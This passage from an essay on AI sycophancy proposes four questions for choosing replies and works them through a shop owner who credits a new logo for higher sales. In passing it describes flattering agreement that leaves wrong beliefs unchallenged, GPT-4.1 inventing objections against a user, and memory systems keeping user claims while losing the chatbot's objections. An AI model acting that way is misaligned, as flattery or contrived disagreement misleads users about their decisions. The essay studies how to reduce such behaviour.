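These results provide limited guidance for designing an assistant. The effect of combining agreement with compliments was small, and people rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). Conversations lasted about six minutes, and people's attitudes to self-driving cars did not change overall. The balanced chatbots gave pros and cons whatever the person said, which suits an open question about technology better than a clear mistake. If the shop's records showed that sales had risen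 before the new logo went up, telling the owner that there are good arguments on both sides would be misleading.

### Four questions for choosing a reply

Separate findings on explaining, tutoring, listening and correcting beliefs suggest four questions an assistant could use to choose a reply. No experiment described here tested these questions as a procedure, so they are an inference.

1. Does what the user says or plans depend on a fact they may have wrong? If it doesn't, there may be nothing to correct. If it does, the reply should deal with that fact specifically, since facts did most of the work in changing people's minds about conspiracy theories.
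2. Could the user answer a question about it? A question can bring out something they have forgotten or not connected with the problem, but it can't supply what they never knew.
3. Has any evidence come from outside the user's own reasoning? A user and a chatbot can discuss a theory for an hour without learning whether it is true. If nothing has tested the theory, the assistant should offer a relevant fact or suggest a check. If something has, the assistant should say what the evidence supports, even if that means agreeing.
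4. What did the user ask for? Someone who wants a verdict, a summary or a sympathetic ear needs a different reply, even if the facts are the same. The request should also affect how much of the reply goes to a correction nobody asked for, though an expensive or irreversible decision is a reason to mention a doubt anyway.

An assistant can be friendly whatever the answers are, so tone isn't on the list. It only has to avoid praise that implies a judgment it hasn't made. If the owner is checking, "It's good that you're checking before you spend the money" is true whether or not the logo worked, but "Great call" implies that the plan is sound.

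### A reply to the shop owner

The owner's plan to spend the rest of the budget on branding depends on the claim that the new logo raised sales. The claim hasn't been tested and may be wrong, since sales could have risen at the same time because of the season. The owner probably knows what else changed then. Although the owner hasn't asked a question, someone who describes a plan before spending the money would usually want to hear about a serious problem with it.

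A suitable reply might be:

> Sales went up after the new logo, and you think the logo is the reason. It could be, but a busy season or a price cut at the same time could also have raised sales. Before you commit the rest of the budget, you could compare those weeks with the same weeks last year. If sales rose by about as much then, the logo probably isn't the main reason. Did anything else change around that time, such as your prices or a competitor's opening hours?

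The assistant restates the observation and the causal claim separately, so the owner can accept the observation and still doubt the causal claim. It then suggests other causes before asking for more information. It doesn't ask why the owner thinks the logo worked, because explaining a belief can make it harder to give up.

The suggested comparison could also count against the theory, unlike a list of other shops that did well after a redesign. The owner can make the comparison without trusting the chatbot. The chatbot doesn't claim that nearby shops had the same rise, because it has no information about them.

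The owner can probably answer the final question. It is also open enough that the answer could include something the chatbot couldn't have guessed, such as roadworks that sent more people past the shop.

### Changing one condition at a time

Small changes in the situation can call for quite different replies. Each row of the table changes one thing about the owner's original message.

| What changes | Suitable reply |
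|---|---|
| The owner bought the shop recently and doesn't know how it did before | "You can't tell yet, because you have nothing to compare these sales with. Could the previous owner send you last year's figures? Until then, I'd hold back most of the budget." |
| The owner shares records in which sales started rising two weeks before the new logo | "Your records show sales rising two weeks before the new logo went up, so something else must have started the rise." |
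| The owner changed the logo at one of two similar branches, and sales rose only there | "That's much better evidence. A busy season would probably have helped both branches, so the logo is now a likely cause." |
| The owner asks for three slogans for new packaging | Three slogans, followed by: "Before you pay for printing, it's worth checking whether sales rose at this time last year too." |
| The owner asks for the best case for branding, to show a business partner | The best honest case, followed by: "Your partner may ask how you know it was the logo. Last year's figures would help you answer." |
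| The owner replies, "I'm telling you, it was the logo" | "You may be right, but I still can't tell from the timing. Last year's figures are the quickest way to check." |

When the owner doesn't know the shop's history, asking "What else changed?" would probably get a guess, so the reply names the missing information and someone who may have it. When the records are in the conversation, the assistant should tell the owner what they show, because asking "When did sales start to rise?" would make the owner search for something the assistant had already found.

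In the two-branch case, the assistant should agree with the owner. An assistant strongly instructed not to be sycophantic might invent an objection here, much as GPT-4.1 turned against the user. Some doubt is still reasonable, since one branch could have had a good month by chance. The assistant could suggest changing the other branch's logo to see whether sales rise there too, but it should make clear that the owner's claim is now much better supported.

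Requests for slogans or a one-sided case are legitimate, and the assistant should fulfill them. One sentence about the untested claim is enough. If the owner has read it and wants to go ahead, repeating it with every slogan would be nagging. Similarly, under the 2025 Spec, the model should note a concern briefly and, once the user understands the concern, respect their decision.

The owner's insistence that it was the logo adds no evidence, so the assistant's assessment shouldn't change. A new reason could change it, such as several new customers saying they came in because of the sign. The assistant should then address what those customers said, and might ask how many there were.

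An assistant's notes for later conversations should include the doubt as well as the claim. "Owner believes the logo raised sales; last year's figures not yet checked" would be safer than "New logo raised sales". Bensal and colleagues found that commercial memory systems tended to keep what the user claimed and lose the chatbot's objections.

### When restating is enough

Restatement is enough when the user wants an accurate record of what they said. For example, the owner might ask for a summary of the plan to send to a partner. The assistant can restate the causal claim as the owner's view without arguing against it, but should include the price cut if the owner mentioned one. Leaving it out would be selective reflection, and the partner couldn't tell that anything was missing. A short restatement before a long task also lets the owner correct a misunderstanding before the assistant starts.

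Reflecting a user's words back can also be enough when they are describing a feeling. If a business owner writes, "Sales dropped again and I feel I've let my staff down", they know better than a chatbot what they feel. For conversations about mental health, the 2025 Spec told the model to help people feel heard and explore what they are experiencing, rather than focus on fixing the problem. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirming replies, and they argue that removing all such affirmation could be a mistake.

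A reply can accept a feeling without accepting a conclusion drawn from it. If a shop owner says, "My staff would be better off if I closed the shop tomorrow," a good reply acknowledges their distress but also addresses the prediction and the drastic plan. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that their friends never understand them and wonders about giving up on them all. The acceptable reply sympathises, points out that friends who don't understand at first may still care, and asks whether the user has told their friends how they feel. The unacceptable reply agrees that people let you down and encourages the user to rely on the chatbot.

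Adding facts isn't always the right alternative to restating. In the Reddit discussions, one person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT made the anxiety worse by supplying illness statistics on request. The figures may well have been accurate, but a more useful reply might have asked what prompted the question or, if earlier messages showed that the person was looking for reassurance again, gently pointed that out.

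Restating is also risky when the belief may be a symptom of illness. The 2025 Spec discusses a user who thinks that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In OpenAI's model answer for a user who shows no distress, the assistant asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention something the user was thinking about. This is a good question by the standard of the number puzzles, because it prompts the user to look for cases that could count against the belief. But the assistant first says that the user seems to have noticed "a strong link", which the user could easily take as confirmation. If the user is also stressed, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop exploring the belief and suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

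### When a question is evasive or patronising

Replying with a question is evasive when the user has asked for an answer and the assistant has one. If the owner asks, "Should I spend the money now, yes or no?", a good reply is "Not yet", followed by the reason. "What do you think?" would give the owner no new information. In a more serious example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week, and the acceptable reply explains the risk of overdose directly instead of asking how the user feels about the habit.

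Leading questions can also conceal what the assistant thinks. If the assistant has concluded that the timing proves very little, asking "Do you think the timing is enough?" invites the owner to guess the expected answer. It would be more honest to say "I don't think the timing is enough" and explain why. The 2025 Spec warns that a lack of openness can make people suspect a "hidden agenda" and feel that the model is steering them.

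A tutor has more reason to withhold an answer, because the student is there to learn how to find it. An owner may welcome a series of questions if they have turned on a learning mode or said "I want to get better at reading my sales figures", but probably not if they have to pay a printer this afternoon.

Questions become patronising when the user has already answered them. Suppose the owner writes that prices didn't change, sales were flat in the same weeks last year, and two neighbouring shops had an ordinary month. Asking "Have you considered the season?" would suggest that the assistant hadn't read the message. It would do better to acknowledge that these checks make the logo a more likely cause of the rise, and raise something the owner hasn't covered, such as whether one large order accounts for it.

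Some clarifying questions waste the user's time. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers a reply that lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and offers to help if the user meant another Rochester. The 2025 Spec's general rule is to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. An assistant can safely assume that the owner's "branding" includes packaging, but it should ask how much of the shop's savings the owner can afford to lose.

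### Where the procedure could fail

The assistant has to judge whether the user may have a fact wrong, and a sycophantic model will tend to decide that they don't. It would then leave the owner's causal claim unchallenged, even if it carefully followed the rest of the procedure. The research on rephrasing suggests that the assistant could reduce this risk by first answering a neutral question, such as "A shop's sales rose after it changed its logo. What could explain this?", and then using that answer to write its reply to the owner. None of the experiments described here has shown that combining these steps improves people's judgments.

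*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) raises a more general objection to any such procedure, arguing that developers can't specify in advance every situation in which a model should agree. It recommends that models learn to reason about when to defer, what standing they have on a subject, and what counts as grounds for disagreement. The four questions leave room for this because they don't prescribe a fixed reply. But they give little guidance on who should defer when the user and the chatbot each have partial knowledge. For example, the owner knows the customers, while the chatbot has more information about how often businesses mistake a seasonal rise for the effect of a change they made.

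Mowshowitz argues that many of the new Spec's examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases, and the same complaint could apply to the shop owner's original message. A harder case is an owner who says, "I'd want the new branding even if it didn't sell anything, because I'm proud of this place." The causal claim may still be wrong, but the plan no longer depends on it. The assistant should help with the branding, and might ask whether the shop can afford it if sales return to their earlier level.
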